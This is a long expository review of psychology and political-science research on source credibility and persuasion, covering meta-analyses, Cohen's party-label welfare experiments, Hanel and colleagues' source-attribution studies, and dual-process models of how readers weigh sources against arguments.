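In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of experiments and found that the more credible source usually persuades more, and that both expertise and trustworthiness contribute to this effect. Results differ on which contributes more. Elliott McGinnies and Charles Ward reported in 1980 that a trustworthy source was more persuasive whether or not it was an expert, while other researchers found the largest effects for expertise.

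More recent work has not settled the question. Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, point out that two earlier meta-analyses contradict each other. One found that people believed commercial information more when they considered its source trustworthy, while the other found no reliable relationship for health information. In *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility* (2026), doctors marked medical claims as true or false. The doctors' patient ratings had a larger effect on how persuasive people found them than their years of experience did. But a good rating may suggest skill as well as honesty, so this comparison does not cleanly separate trustworthiness from expertise.

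There may be no general answer to whether expertise or trustworthiness matters more. A source is reliable only if it is both competent and honest. If the two are independent, the reliability r in the Bayesian model is the probability of competence multiplied by the probability of honesty. For an engineer whom readers consider 90% likely to be competent and 50% likely to be honest, r is 0.45. Raising the probability of honesty to 60% adds 0.09 to r, while raising the probability of competence to 100% adds only 0.05. For an amateur whom readers consider honest, raising the probability of competence has the larger effect. An experiment will therefore tend to find a larger effect for whichever quality its readers have more reason to doubt.

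Pornpitakpan also described cases in which the less credible source persuades more. The best known comes from a 1978 experiment by Brian Sternthal and colleagues on a proposed consumer protection agency. People who already favoured the proposal supported it more strongly after reading a case for it by a moderately credible author than after reading the same case by a highly credible one. The researchers argued that supporters relied on the highly credible author to make the case, but thought of more reasons of their own when the author seemed less credible. The Bayesian model cannot produce this result by changing r alone, because a more reliable source making the same claim always raises belief at least as much.

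### How large the effect is

The data Kumkale and Albarracín collected give the best estimate for the classic experiments. Immediately after the message, agreement differed between readers with credible and non-credible sources by 0.45 or 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. A difference of 0.49 means that if you pick one reader at random from each group, the reader with the credible source agrees more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the source had no effect. At the later measurement, the difference had fallen to about 0.25, which corresponds to 57%.

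Some of these experiments included a baseline that the Yale experiments lacked, a message with no source. Messages from credible sources were only 0.09 more persuasive than this baseline, a difference that may be due to chance, while messages from non-credible sources were 0.31 less persuasive. So the effect was mostly a penalty for low credibility, as Hovland and Weiss had suspected. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that people take an unlabelled message to come from a credible source unless they learn otherwise. That assumption suits a printed article in a psychology experiment, but it may not hold everywhere. In Huber and colleagues' study, for example, peer reviewers strongly favoured a Nobel laureate over an anonymous author.

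Results also vary considerably around the average. By a standard calculation from the published figures, about 45% of the variation among the 45 data sets in the immediate comparison reflects real differences rather than chance. Some of the variation depends on readers' ability and motivation to think about the message. The evidence is also narrow. In the meta-analysis, 88% of the data sets came from university students and 89% from the United States, and the average publication year was 1979.

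Experiments on social media point to a somewhat smaller effect, though on a different measure. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (2026) combined 18 experiments with 14,188 participants. Cues such as an authoritative source or endorsements from other users made information seem more credible, by 0.31 on a scale almost identical to d. Sources had more influence than endorsements, and students reacted more strongly than others.

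Ou and Ho report a stronger relationship in their meta-analysis of 85 studies. Source credibility was one of three factors that had a large correlation with belief in the information, along with message quality and ease of processing. But a correlation between ratings of credibility and belief doesn't show that the source influenced belief, because readers also judge a source by its message.

### From belief to behaviour

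Someone may believe a doctor's advice and still not follow it. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, therefore examines behaviour separately from attitudes. It covers research up to June 2024.

*Communication Strategies to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a review of 61 studies, found that the source of a message influenced people's intention to get vaccinated more consistently than the message's framing did. Experts and general practitioners were the most important sources.

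A label's effect can also fade much earlier. In *Social Media Health Information Formats and Endometriosis Treatment-Seeking Intentions* (2026), a randomised trial with about 1,470 participants, people saw an Instagram post from either the World Health Organization or an anonymous user. The organisation's name raised the source's perceived credibility by only 0.29 points, a standardised difference of about 0.25. It had no detectable effect on participants' perceived norms about having a laparoscopy (the keyhole operation studied in the trial) or on their confidence that they could get one.

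## Party labels: experiments on human readers

A party's name on a policy can indicate expertise, as a physicist's name does on an article about submarines, but it also shows readers whether the policy comes from their own side. Experiments on party labels mostly measure how much readers agree with a position, which depends on their values as well as on facts. The label reversed people's preferences in some of these experiments and mattered less than the policy itself in others.

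### Cohen's welfare experiments

The best-known experiments are in Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003). He wrote two versions of a newspaper report about a proposed welfare programme. In the generous version, the programme paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus $200 for each additional child. It also provided full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps, help with housing and day care, job training and two years of college tuition. Benefits lasted up to eight years, with a guaranteed job afterwards. In the stringent version, the programme paid $250 a month, plus $50 for each additional child, and offered only partial medical insurance. Benefits ended permanently after 18 months. No existing programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

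The report also put support for the programme at either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse, and it quoted a politician from each party. Participants thought the study was about memory for current events.

All the participants were students with firm political views. Liberals had to be strong Democrats who favoured welfare, conservatives had to be strong Republicans who were cool towards it, and both had to feel strongly about the issue. Depending on the term, only 7% to 38% of the students Cohen surveyed qualified as liberals and 4% to 17% as conservatives. Study 1 began with 48 liberals and 31 conservatives. Cohen excluded seven of these students, which left about nine for each combination of politics, policy and label.

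On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals' average support was 5.46 when Democrats backed the programme and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives' average support was 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it.

| Average support, 1 to 7 | Democrats back generous version | Democrats back stringent version | Republicans back generous version | Republicans back stringent version |
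|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal students | 5.22 | 5.70 | 3.75 | 2.55 |
| Conservative students | 2.38 | 3.00 | 6.13 | 4.86 |

Cohen concluded that the party label had eliminated the influence of the policy's content, but this is true only of the average across the two labels. Both groups preferred the generous version by more than a point when Republicans backed the programme, and the stringent version by about half a point when Democrats backed it. Each party was therefore more persuasive when it backed the version that people did not expect it to back.

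Cohen had not predicted this interaction between source and text, and the evidence is much stronger for the Republican half than for the Democratic half. He suggested that people may prefer moderates, may think harder about surprising messages, or may trust sources that speak against their own interests, as the Bayesian account predicts. Whatever the reason, the students had clearly noticed the policy's content.

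Study 2 used only liberals, 54 in all, and added a condition without party labels. In that condition, they preferred the generous programme to the stringent one, by 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the stringent programme and Republicans the generous one, the preference reversed, as the stringent programme's score rose to 5.00 and the generous one's fell to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

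The politicians' quotations could have influenced the students apart from the party's position. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotations and gave only the percentage of each party in favour. Support for the generous programme was 5.20 without a label and 4.07 when Democrats opposed it. The party's position therefore had an effect on its own, although it left these students roughly neutral about the programme rather than against it.

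A party's support might also have changed what readers compared the policy with. If Democrats backed $250 a month, readers might assume that the Republican alternative was even lower. Study 3 therefore showed 31 conservatives both programmes side by side. Without labels, they preferred the stringent programme, by 4.71 to 3.00. When Republicans backed the generous programme and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous one, by 5.00 to 3.57.

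The reversals are large and appear in both political camps, but the samples were small and consisted of committed partisans. The reports always gave both parties' positions, so the reversals could reflect loyalty to one's own party, dislike of the other, or both.

### What the label did to the policy

Cohen's Study 4 examined how a party label changes readers' idea of a policy. In the study, 49 liberal students read a report on a programme that guaranteed job training and work to people on welfare. Some were also told that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it. Average support was 4.97 without this label and 3.67 with it. The students then wrote an editorial that they believed would help inform public policy. Of those who saw no label, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those who saw the label wrote against it.

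Two coders, who did not know which report each student had read, recorded how the editorials described the programme. Of the students who saw no label, 16% described a programme that was stringent on balance, compared with 54% of those who read that Democrats opposed it. Students who saw no label imagined that the programme would help poor people to find work and support themselves, while many of those who saw the label thought it would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor". The report did not specify the quality of the jobs, and the students made assumptions about it that suited their party's position. This resembles Asch's explanation of the Jefferson quotation, that the name changed what people thought they were judging.

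The label also changed which values the students emphasised. Without it, they gave similar weight to personal responsibility and to humanitarian help. When the label showed Democrats opposing the programme, the students gave more weight to humanitarian help.

Cohen calculated that these changes, together with how conservative the students thought the programme was, could account for the label's whole effect on support. However, a student who had already decided to oppose the programme would probably also describe it harshly, so the calculation does not prove that the students' changed view of the programme caused their opposition. *What's in a Cue?*, a conference paper on six experiments in the United States and Denmark, gives more direct evidence for part of the explanation. It reports that a party cue alone can lead people to draw conclusions about a policy's content and immediate consequences.

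Cohen also varied the report's arguments for the job programme. One version appealed to economic and ethical principles, and the other cited scientific evidence that the programme worked. Students rated the appeals to principle as strong when they saw no label and as weak when Democrats opposed the programme. They rated the scientific evidence as equally strong with or without the label. Yet the label reduced support whichever version they had read, so a student could recognise a strong argument for the programme and still follow the party in opposing it.

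In all four studies, the students denied that party had influenced them much. In Study 1, they rated from 1 to 7 how much various factors had contributed to their opinion. The details of the proposal averaged 5.71, their own philosophy of government 5.88, and the views of the typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. In Study 4, they rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.43 on themselves, 5.24 on the average Democrat at their school and 5.61 on the average Republican.

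Students who saw a party label did not rate the party's influence reliably higher than students who saw none. Cohen took this as evidence that they were unaware of the influence. But the rating was about half a point higher with the label in Studies 2, 3 and 4 and in the follow-up without quotations. Each sample was too small to establish a difference of that size, so the students may have been slightly aware of the influence while greatly underestimating it.

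### Labels on statements that both sides accept

Liberals and conservatives already disagreed about welfare before Cohen showed them a label. In *The source attribution effect*, Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues (2018) tested whether labels can also divide people over statements that both sides would otherwise accept. They ran four studies, each with a blind condition, on a total of 2,182 participants in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

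The first two studies used religious labels, which work like party labels because they identify a group that readers belong to or reject. In Study 1, 162 British and American atheists rated their agreement with eight verses on a scale from 1 to 7. The verses appear in both the Christian Old Testament and the Tanakh, the Jewish scriptures, so either label was true. Agreement averaged 4.45 both without a label and with the Tanakh label, and 4.12 with the Bible label. Agreement was about half a standard deviation lower with the Bible label, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hanel and colleagues suggest that these atheists considered Christians, but not Jews, a rival group.

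In Study 2, German atheists and Christians rated Bible verses and sayings by Greek philosophers, either with no label or with every statement attributed to the Bible. For verses that the researchers expected both groups to like, the label lowered atheists' agreement by 0.40 standard deviations and raised Christians' by 0.51. The label also raised Christians' agreement with the philosophers' sayings by 0.64 standard deviations but hardly changed atheists' ratings of them. It did not reliably change ratings of verses that both groups disliked, such as one that demands a life for a life.

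In Study 3, run in the week before the 2016 American presidential election, 623 people rated their agreement with quotations from Democratic and Republican politicians, including Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The quotations carried the correct label, a swapped label or none. The researchers also placed each participant on a scale from strongly Democratic to strongly Republican. Swapping the label reversed which party's supporters agreed more. For quotations from Democrats, agreement fell by 0.56 points with each unit towards the Republican end of the scale under the correct label, but rose by 0.59 under a Republican's name and by 0.16 without a label. For quotations from Republicans, agreement rose by 0.55 points per unit under the correct label and by 0.20 without a label, but fell by 0.66 under a Democrat's name.

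In Study 4, 632 British participants rated statements of common values, such as the importance of treating everyone equally. The researchers attributed the statements to Theresa May (then Conservative leader), Jeremy Corbyn (then Labour leader), or nobody. Compared with no attribution, Corbyn's name raised agreement among Labour supporters and lowered it among Conservatives. May's name had no detectable effect of this kind. Both names also tended to lower agreement on average, so naming any politician may have reduced agreement. But participants still agreed with every statement on average, whoever had supposedly made it.

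Hanel and colleagues also calculated how much the two groups' answers overlapped, with 100% meaning that the distributions were identical. The last two columns of the table show their figures converted to approximate values of d.

| Groups | Overlap without a label | Overlap with a label | Gap without a label (d) | Gap with a label (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheists and Christians | 71% | 47% | 0.74 | 1.44 |
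| Democrats and Republicans | 83% | 55% | 0.43 | 1.20 |
| Conservative and Labour supporters | 94% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Party labels roughly doubled or tripled the gap between the groups in each case. The gap in Britain was still small because the groups had agreed almost completely to begin with.

The researchers expected some people to be more susceptible than others, and the clearest difference was that strong party supporters reacted more than weak ones in both political studies. Most of the other characteristics they tested made no consistent difference, including how strongly atheists identified with being atheists, trust in party leaders, fear of reproach from fellow supporters, discomfort about disagreeing with the party, and how strongly people felt about politics. Education mattered in Study 1, where the Bible label affected mainly less educated atheists, but not in Study 3. Asking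 participants in Study 3 to think carefully instead of answering quickly did not change the effect.

These statements contain very little that a reader could check. Hanel and colleagues mention May's slogan "Strong and stable leadership" in their introduction. It could mean many things, and the speaker's identity is a reasonable clue to the intended meaning. The studies therefore show that a label can create disagreement over vague statements, but not that it would outweigh a detailed argument.

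Hanel and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross, in which Jews and Palestinians agreed less with a plan for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Psychologists call this *reactive devaluation*, meaning that people value a proposal less because an opponent made it. Some caution is reasonable, since the opponent presumably expects to benefit from the proposal and may know more about how it would work. But if both sides reject any plan the other proposes, they may miss one that both would have accepted from a neutral author.

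### When the policy matters as much as the party

In 2011, the political scientist John Bullock challenged the idea that party outweighs policy. In two experiments with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults, he varied both the content of a health-care policy and the parties' positions on it. Participants read a 16-paragraph news article, with ten paragraphs about the policy. Changing the policy from an expansion of benefits to a reduction moved attitudes by 21% to 28%, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9% to 11%. Party cues also did not stop people from taking in the policy's details.

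Cohen gave his participants exact payments and time limits, and students in his blind conditions clearly distinguished between the two programmes, so Bullock's results do not show that Cohen's participants lacked information. Differences between the samples are more likely to explain part of the gap in results. Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, while Bullock's much larger samples were of adults. Nobody has run both sets of materials on the same people, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the readers and how much from the policies.

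Party and ideology are hard to separate because most Republicans are conservative and most Democrats are liberal. To separate them, Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used the fact that Donald Trump had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy. Many Republicans accepted his position in either direction, though they should have resisted his liberal statements if they cared mainly about conservative principles. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him.

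Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principles do. Their results support Cohen on that point, but show that some people are much more receptive to a party cue than others. Less knowledgeable people were more likely to follow the leader in their study, whereas knowledge made no difference in Cohen's, perhaps because his students had rated their own knowledge and all belonged to a fairly narrow group. Following Trump is not necessarily a sign of blind loyalty, since someone who knows little about an issue has more reason to rely on a trusted politician.

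Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether loyalty makes people dismiss arguments against their party's position, in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, using 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Before giving an opinion on an issue, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

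Halber describes one example in *Study: Voters are open to messages that go against their party doctrine*. Trump voters judged whether the military should be allowed to use waterboarding on suspected terrorists. The message against waterboarding cited a 2014 Senate report and argued that such methods rarely produce reliable intelligence. Some participants also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

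If loyalty made Trump voters dismiss the message, the message would have a smaller effect on those who knew Trump's position. The researchers found no evidence of a smaller effect across the 24 issues. The leader's position often changed attitudes more than the message did, but people seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them together.

Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks. As in Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment, a party cue can have a large effect on a reader's opinion without stopping the reader from responding to arguments.

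This may not hold when the party label is attached to the argument itself. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports that corrective information reduced people's belief that vaccines were harmful, but only when it came from a member of their own party. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. Readers in that study had to decide whether to believe the person supplying the facts. In the study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, the leader disagreed with the message but had not written it, so distrust of the messenger was not an issue.

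### When party labels dominate

Party labels influence readers most when a policy is unfamiliar, its consequences are unclear and readers feel strongly attached to a party. The labels matter less when readers can see how a policy would affect people or goals they care about.

Dennis Chong and Kevin Mullinix found, in research they described for the LSE (2019), that party cues influenced opinions less when a policy's ideological direction was obvious than when it was ambiguous. Democrats choosing between a sales tax and an income tax were willing to support whichever one their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from poorer people. A figure or a tax rate alone may not be enough, because readers also need to know how it relates to their values.

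Hanel and colleagues' instruction to think carefully failed, which fits Tappin and McKay's finding that policy information weakens party cues but effort alone does not. Thinking harder about a vague statement gives the reader no new facts. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of Tappin and McKay's two experiments, adds that the effect of information varied by issue. It also notes that some people may use policy details to judge the policy for themselves, while others may use them to work out which position their social group would favour, so weaker reliance on the party label does not prove independent judgement.

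The label also needs to be relevant to the topic. Hanel and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Natalie Wyer gave Democrats and Republicans arguments attributed to members of either party. Participants were swayed more by arguments attributed to their own party when the topic was legalising euthanasia. The effect was weaker or absent when the topic was whether undergraduates should have to earn more credits, which has little to do with party.

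Readers can also become less willing to follow their own party if they doubt its motives. Robison (2021), in *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, ran three survey experiments with just over 5,000 American partisans, on air traffic control and tax policy. Some read that their party supported a proposal, and others also read that lobbying or donations had influenced its position. Suggesting outside influence reduced people's willingness to follow the party, although less consistently in a fourth experiment. This happened even when the outside group was one of the party's usual allies. Participants still thought that their party had the better arguments and that the policy would have good results. As in Cohen's job-training study, agreement with a position changed separately from ratings of the arguments for it.

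The rival party's position does not always push people away. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who already knew their own party's view still took the rival party's position into account when they could answer on a continuous scale rather than only for or against. A yes-or-no question may therefore make partisans look more opposed than they are.

Most of these experiments state the party's position plainly. Ordinary news coverage makes it less obvious and gives more detail about the policy itself. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested cues as they occur in real news and found that they barely changed most people's views on policy. The large effects Cohen found are therefore a better guide to how a prominent label can affect committed partisans than to how party labels usually affect newspaper readers.

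## How human readers process a source

A reader may rate an argument for free buses more highly when the Bus Users' League has signed it than when the Drivers' Association has. She may have skimmed the argument and relied on the name, read it in full but more charitably, or wanted the League to be right. Any of these would produce the same source effect, so psychologists try to tell them apart by also varying factors such as the quality of the arguments and how much the topic matters to the reader.

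### The source as a shortcut

Two theories from around 1980 hold that people rely on the source when they lack the motivation or ability to think about the arguments. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*, people who elaborate, meaning they think about the reasons for a position, take the "central route" to an opinion. People who take the "peripheral route" base their opinion on a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise. Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which carefully examines the available information, from heuristic processing, which applies rules of thumb such as "experts know best".

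Chaiken and Ledgerwood, in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain when people go beyond the rule of thumb. People prefer to use as little effort as possible, but they also want a certain degree of confidence in each judgement. If an economist's endorsement of a local tax gives a voter enough confidence, she reads no further. A shop owner who would have to pay the tax wants to be surer, so he reads on if he has the time and knowledge.

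Both models therefore predict that when a topic affects people personally, the source matters less and argument quality matters more. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recorded proposal to make final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. They believed they were rating the recording's broadcast quality.

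Listeners heard that the exam would start either the following year, in time to affect them, or in ten years. The proposal came either from a class at a local high school or from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. It gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

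The table shows the students' average attitude to the exam in standard deviations, with zero as the overall average.

| Start of the exam | Commission, strong arguments | Commission, weak arguments | School class, strong arguments | School class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

When the exam was ten years away, attitudes were about 0.7 higher with the Commission as the source than with the school class. When it was a year away, that difference was only about 0.1. The difference in attitudes between strong and weak arguments was about 0.3 when the exam was ten years away and 1.1 when it was a year away.

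The pattern matches the prediction, but the result for the source only just reached statistical significance, with about 18 students in each of the eight groups. Another 18 students gave their opinion without hearing any message, and averaged −0.18. Only the two groups who heard strong arguments about an exam the following year were reliably more favourable than these students. Students with nothing at stake were more favourable when the message was attributed to the Commission than to the school class, but still not reliably more favourable than those who heard no message.

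The arguments also affected students' opinion of the source, and did so more than the label. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, compared with 6.8 when the source was the Commission and 5.7 when it was the school class. On the Bayesian account, readers should use the message to judge the source.

Chaiken (1980) had found a similar pattern with a likeable or unlikeable speaker who gave either two arguments or six. Petty and colleagues objected that six arguments may impress even someone who ignores their content, so they kept the number at eight in their own study. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann reported the same pattern for magazine advertisements endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens.

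Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single process in which people treat both sources and arguments as evidence. On that view, people with little motivation use whatever evidence is easiest to take in. In these experiments that was the source, because its label was short and the arguments took more effort to follow. The experiments therefore do not show that there are two separate routes.

### The source as a bias on careful reading

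In the heuristic-systematic model, a reader can apply a rule of thumb about the source and examine the arguments at the same time. Clearly good or bad arguments can outweigh the source label. When the arguments are ambiguous, the label can influence how the reader interprets them, so even careful readers may show a source effect.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested this with a description of an invented telephone answering machine, the XT-100. The description supposedly came either from *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, or from a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. Some participants believed their opinion would count heavily and the machine would be sold in their area, while the others believed their opinion hardly mattered and the machine would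 be sold elsewhere.

Participants who thought their opinion hardly mattered judged the machine by whether the description was labelled as coming from *Consumer Reports* or Kmart, regardless of its content. Those who thought their opinion mattered followed the arguments when these were clearly strong or weak, and the label had an additional effect only when it agreed with the arguments. When the arguments were ambiguous, the *Consumer Reports* label made these participants' thoughts about the machine more favourable and the Kmart label made them less so. These thoughts accounted for part of the label's effect on attitudes.

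That last step is less certain than the rest. Participants reported their attitudes before they listed their thoughts, so some of the thoughts may have justified attitudes they already held. The editorials in Cohen's job-training study raise the same problem. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), a preliminary study, offers some further support. In it, a credible source biased sad participants' thoughts about an ambiguous message and influenced their attitudes more than it did those of happy participants.

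Chaiken and Ledgerwood also describe a 1998 experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues that used an opinion poll as the cue. Students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed a new exam, according to a poll of either ten people or 1,000. The poll biased the thoughts of students whom the exam would affect, but these more motivated students judged its reliability better, giving more weight to the larger poll. Students whom the exam would not affect followed both polls equally.

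"Bias" here means that the label shifts readers' thoughts in one direction. This is not always a mistake. When a description is mixed, readers can't tell whether the machine's faults matter, and a recommendation from a magazine that tests products is some evidence that they don't. Asch had made a related point about the meaning of short quotations.

### Closer reading and confidence in one's own thoughts

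A source may also affect how closely people read. They may read more closely when the source is an expert who seems worth listening to, or when they distrust the source and are on their guard. *The continued influence effect and situation models* cites research on both possibilities. According to the elaboration likelihood model, the source has this effect mainly on readers who are neither determined to read carefully nor inclined to skim.

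Readers who pay closer attention should distinguish more sharply between strong and weak arguments. In the exam experiment, this gap was somewhat smaller for the Commission than for the school class (1.02 against 1.19 when the exam was planned for the following year, and 0.15 against 0.52 when it was ten years away). Petty and colleagues reported no significant interaction between the source's expertise and the quality of the arguments, and the source did not affect how many arguments students remembered. Quiz scores in the Yale experiment were also almost the same for trusted and distrusted sources. But the exam experiment made motivation either high or low, so it is a poor test of moderately motivated readers.

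There is evidence that people read more closely when a cue and a message disagree. In a 1991 experiment by Maheswaran and Chaiken, participants given an unimportant task processed the message carefully only when it conflicted with the cue, and otherwise relied on the cue. Participants given an important task read carefully in both cases.

Another proposal, called *self-validation*, is that a credible source makes people more confident in their own reactions to a message. A credible source could therefore make a weak argument less persuasive, because readers would be more confident in their unfavourable reactions to it. *Source Credibility and Persuasion* predicts this effect when a message supports what readers already think, because they then want to confirm their view. When a message opposes their view, they may want to defend it instead.

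This prediction is hard to reconcile with Brian Sternthal's consumer agency experiment, where a highly credible author persuaded supporters less than a moderately credible one did, supposedly because the supporters thought of fewer reasons of their own. A highly credible author could reduce the number of supportive thoughts while increasing confidence in each one. Together, the two accounts could explain almost any result unless researchers measure both the number of thoughts and the confidence in them.

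### Group identity

In a 1990 study, Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion found that students were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones when the speaker came from their own university, but that the strength of the arguments made no difference when the speaker came from another. If the students had simply applied the rule "my own group can be trusted", the group label should have raised agreement whatever the arguments were. Instead, they apparently considered the arguments of a member of their own group and gave an outsider's much less attention. On this account, belonging to the reader's group helps a speaker with good arguments but does little for one with bad arguments.

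People may also follow a source to get along with others. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1996 experiment in which participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose opinion they knew. The issue was whether broadcasters should report election results while polls are still open. Some had first read short scenarios that made them think about getting along with people, and others had read scenarios about finding the right answer. The first group expressed opinions much closer to the partner's, although both groups listed about the same number of thoughts on the issue. This kind of source effect may partly reflect what people are willing to say, and it probably matters less in anonymous surveys. In Hanel and colleagues' studies, for example, fear of reproach from fellow supporters made no consistent difference.

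Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested the theory that people resist messages from the other side because the messages seem to attack their identity. If so, people should resist the same message less when it comes from someone with whom they feel *oneness*, a sense of shared identity. To measure oneness, Carpenter and Cruz asked participants how far they would use "we" for themselves and the source, and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best represented the two of them. The message proposed a tax on meat to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, which the researchers expected conservatives to dislike.

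In Study 1, 651 Americans read the proposal as the work of a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation. Sharing the organisation's politics did not make them feel more oneness with it or more willing to promote the tax. Study 2 instead measured the attitudes of 855 participants, who read a proposal from a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agricultural company. Compared with the other sources, the professor changed strong Democrats' attitudes more and strong Republicans' attitudes less. The radio host had no corresponding advantage among Republicans. The professor's effect was small, and all the predictors together explained only 2% of the variation in attitude change. Carpenter and Cruz had adapted the wording to each speaker, so the effect may not be due to the label alone.

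Participants who felt more oneness with the source changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.36. Carpenter and Cruz take this as evidence that oneness helps explain persuasion. But they measured oneness after the message, and people who liked the proposal may have felt closer to whoever made it. The responses to the radio host suggest this happened. Democrats felt more oneness with him than Republicans did, perhaps because he argued for a policy that Democrats liked better.

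### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning explains why the same person trusts an expert on one occasion and dismisses an equally qualified one on another, which the shortcut account does not. Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest that someone who wants to keep an opinion can choose a rule of thumb to suit it. She may think "experts know best" when an expert agrees with her and "outsiders can't be trusted" when one disagrees. If she thinks harder, she may only find more reasons for the conclusion she prefers. Careful thought should then leave the source effect in place, whereas the shortcut account predicts that careful thought will weaken it.

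When Hanel and colleagues told readers to think carefully, the effect of the source persisted, but only for vague statements. Party labels change other things besides readers' motives, so Thaler's experiment with uninformative messages remains the best evidence that political motives can affect trust in a source.

If the motive is to protect one's identity, source effects should be largest among people whose politics are central to how they see themselves. Carpenter and Cruz measured this centrality about two weeks before showing the message. In Study 1, the source affected people's willingness to promote the tax mainly among those whose politics were *less* central to their identity. In Study 2, centrality did not reliably change the source's effect on attitudes to the tax. Hanel and colleagues found larger effects among strong party supporters, but not consistently among people who identified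 strongly as atheists. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that attachment to the issue may matter more than attachment to a party.

Motivated reasoning also cannot explain source effects on topics where people have nothing to defend. Few participants could have had strong feelings about an invented answering machine, and in the exam experiment, the students with the least at stake were influenced most by the source.

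### Readers with and without an existing attitude

Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, tested the shortcut account in a meta-analysis of 54 data sets from 18 reports. They separated studies in which participants probably had no attitude yet, such as those on fictitious products, from studies of familiar issues such as capital punishment. They then compared studies in which participants were more or less able and motivated to think about the message. They judged ability by participants' likely knowledge of the topic and by repetition of the message, and motivation by the topic's relevance to participants.

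The table shows how much more persuasive the credible source was immediately after the message, in standard deviations. The number of data sets is in brackets.

| Condition | No existing attitude | Existing attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 (16) | 0.33 (15) |
| High knowledge | 0.46 (8) | 0.24 (14) |
| Message shown once | 0.78 (10) | 0.27 (29) |
| Message repeated | 0.53 (14) | no data |
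| Low relevance | 0.62 (22) | 0.31 (18) |
| High relevance | 0.73 (2) | 0.33 (10) |

Among people with no existing attitude, the source mattered more when they knew little about the topic. It also mattered more after one exposure than after several, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who already had an attitude, knowledge of the topic made no reliable difference to the source's effect. Kumkale and colleagues conclude that people rely on the source when they have no better basis for judgment, and that an existing attitude is usually a better basis.

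The source's influence also faded fastest among the people it had affected most, those with no existing attitude and limited knowledge. After an average of about two weeks, it had fallen by 0.39 in this group, while persuasion by messages without a named source had fallen by only 0.07. According to theories of persuasion, opinions based on a shortcut fade sooner than opinions based on arguments, so Kumkale and colleagues take the rapid decline as a sign that these people had used a shortcut.

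The results for relevance are less favourable to the theory. Relevance, which the exam experiment varied, made no detectable difference to the immediate effect in either column. Only two data sets combined high relevance with no existing attitude, but the comparison among people with an existing attitude rests on 28 data sets, and the effects were almost identical at high and low relevance.

The contrast between the two columns is also less certain than it looks. Greater knowledge reduced the source effect by 0.29 in the first column and 0.09 in the second. Only the first reduction is statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The evidence is much clearer that the source matters more to people who have no attitude yet, though this also comes from comparing different studies,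 and fictitious products differ from capital punishment in many ways.

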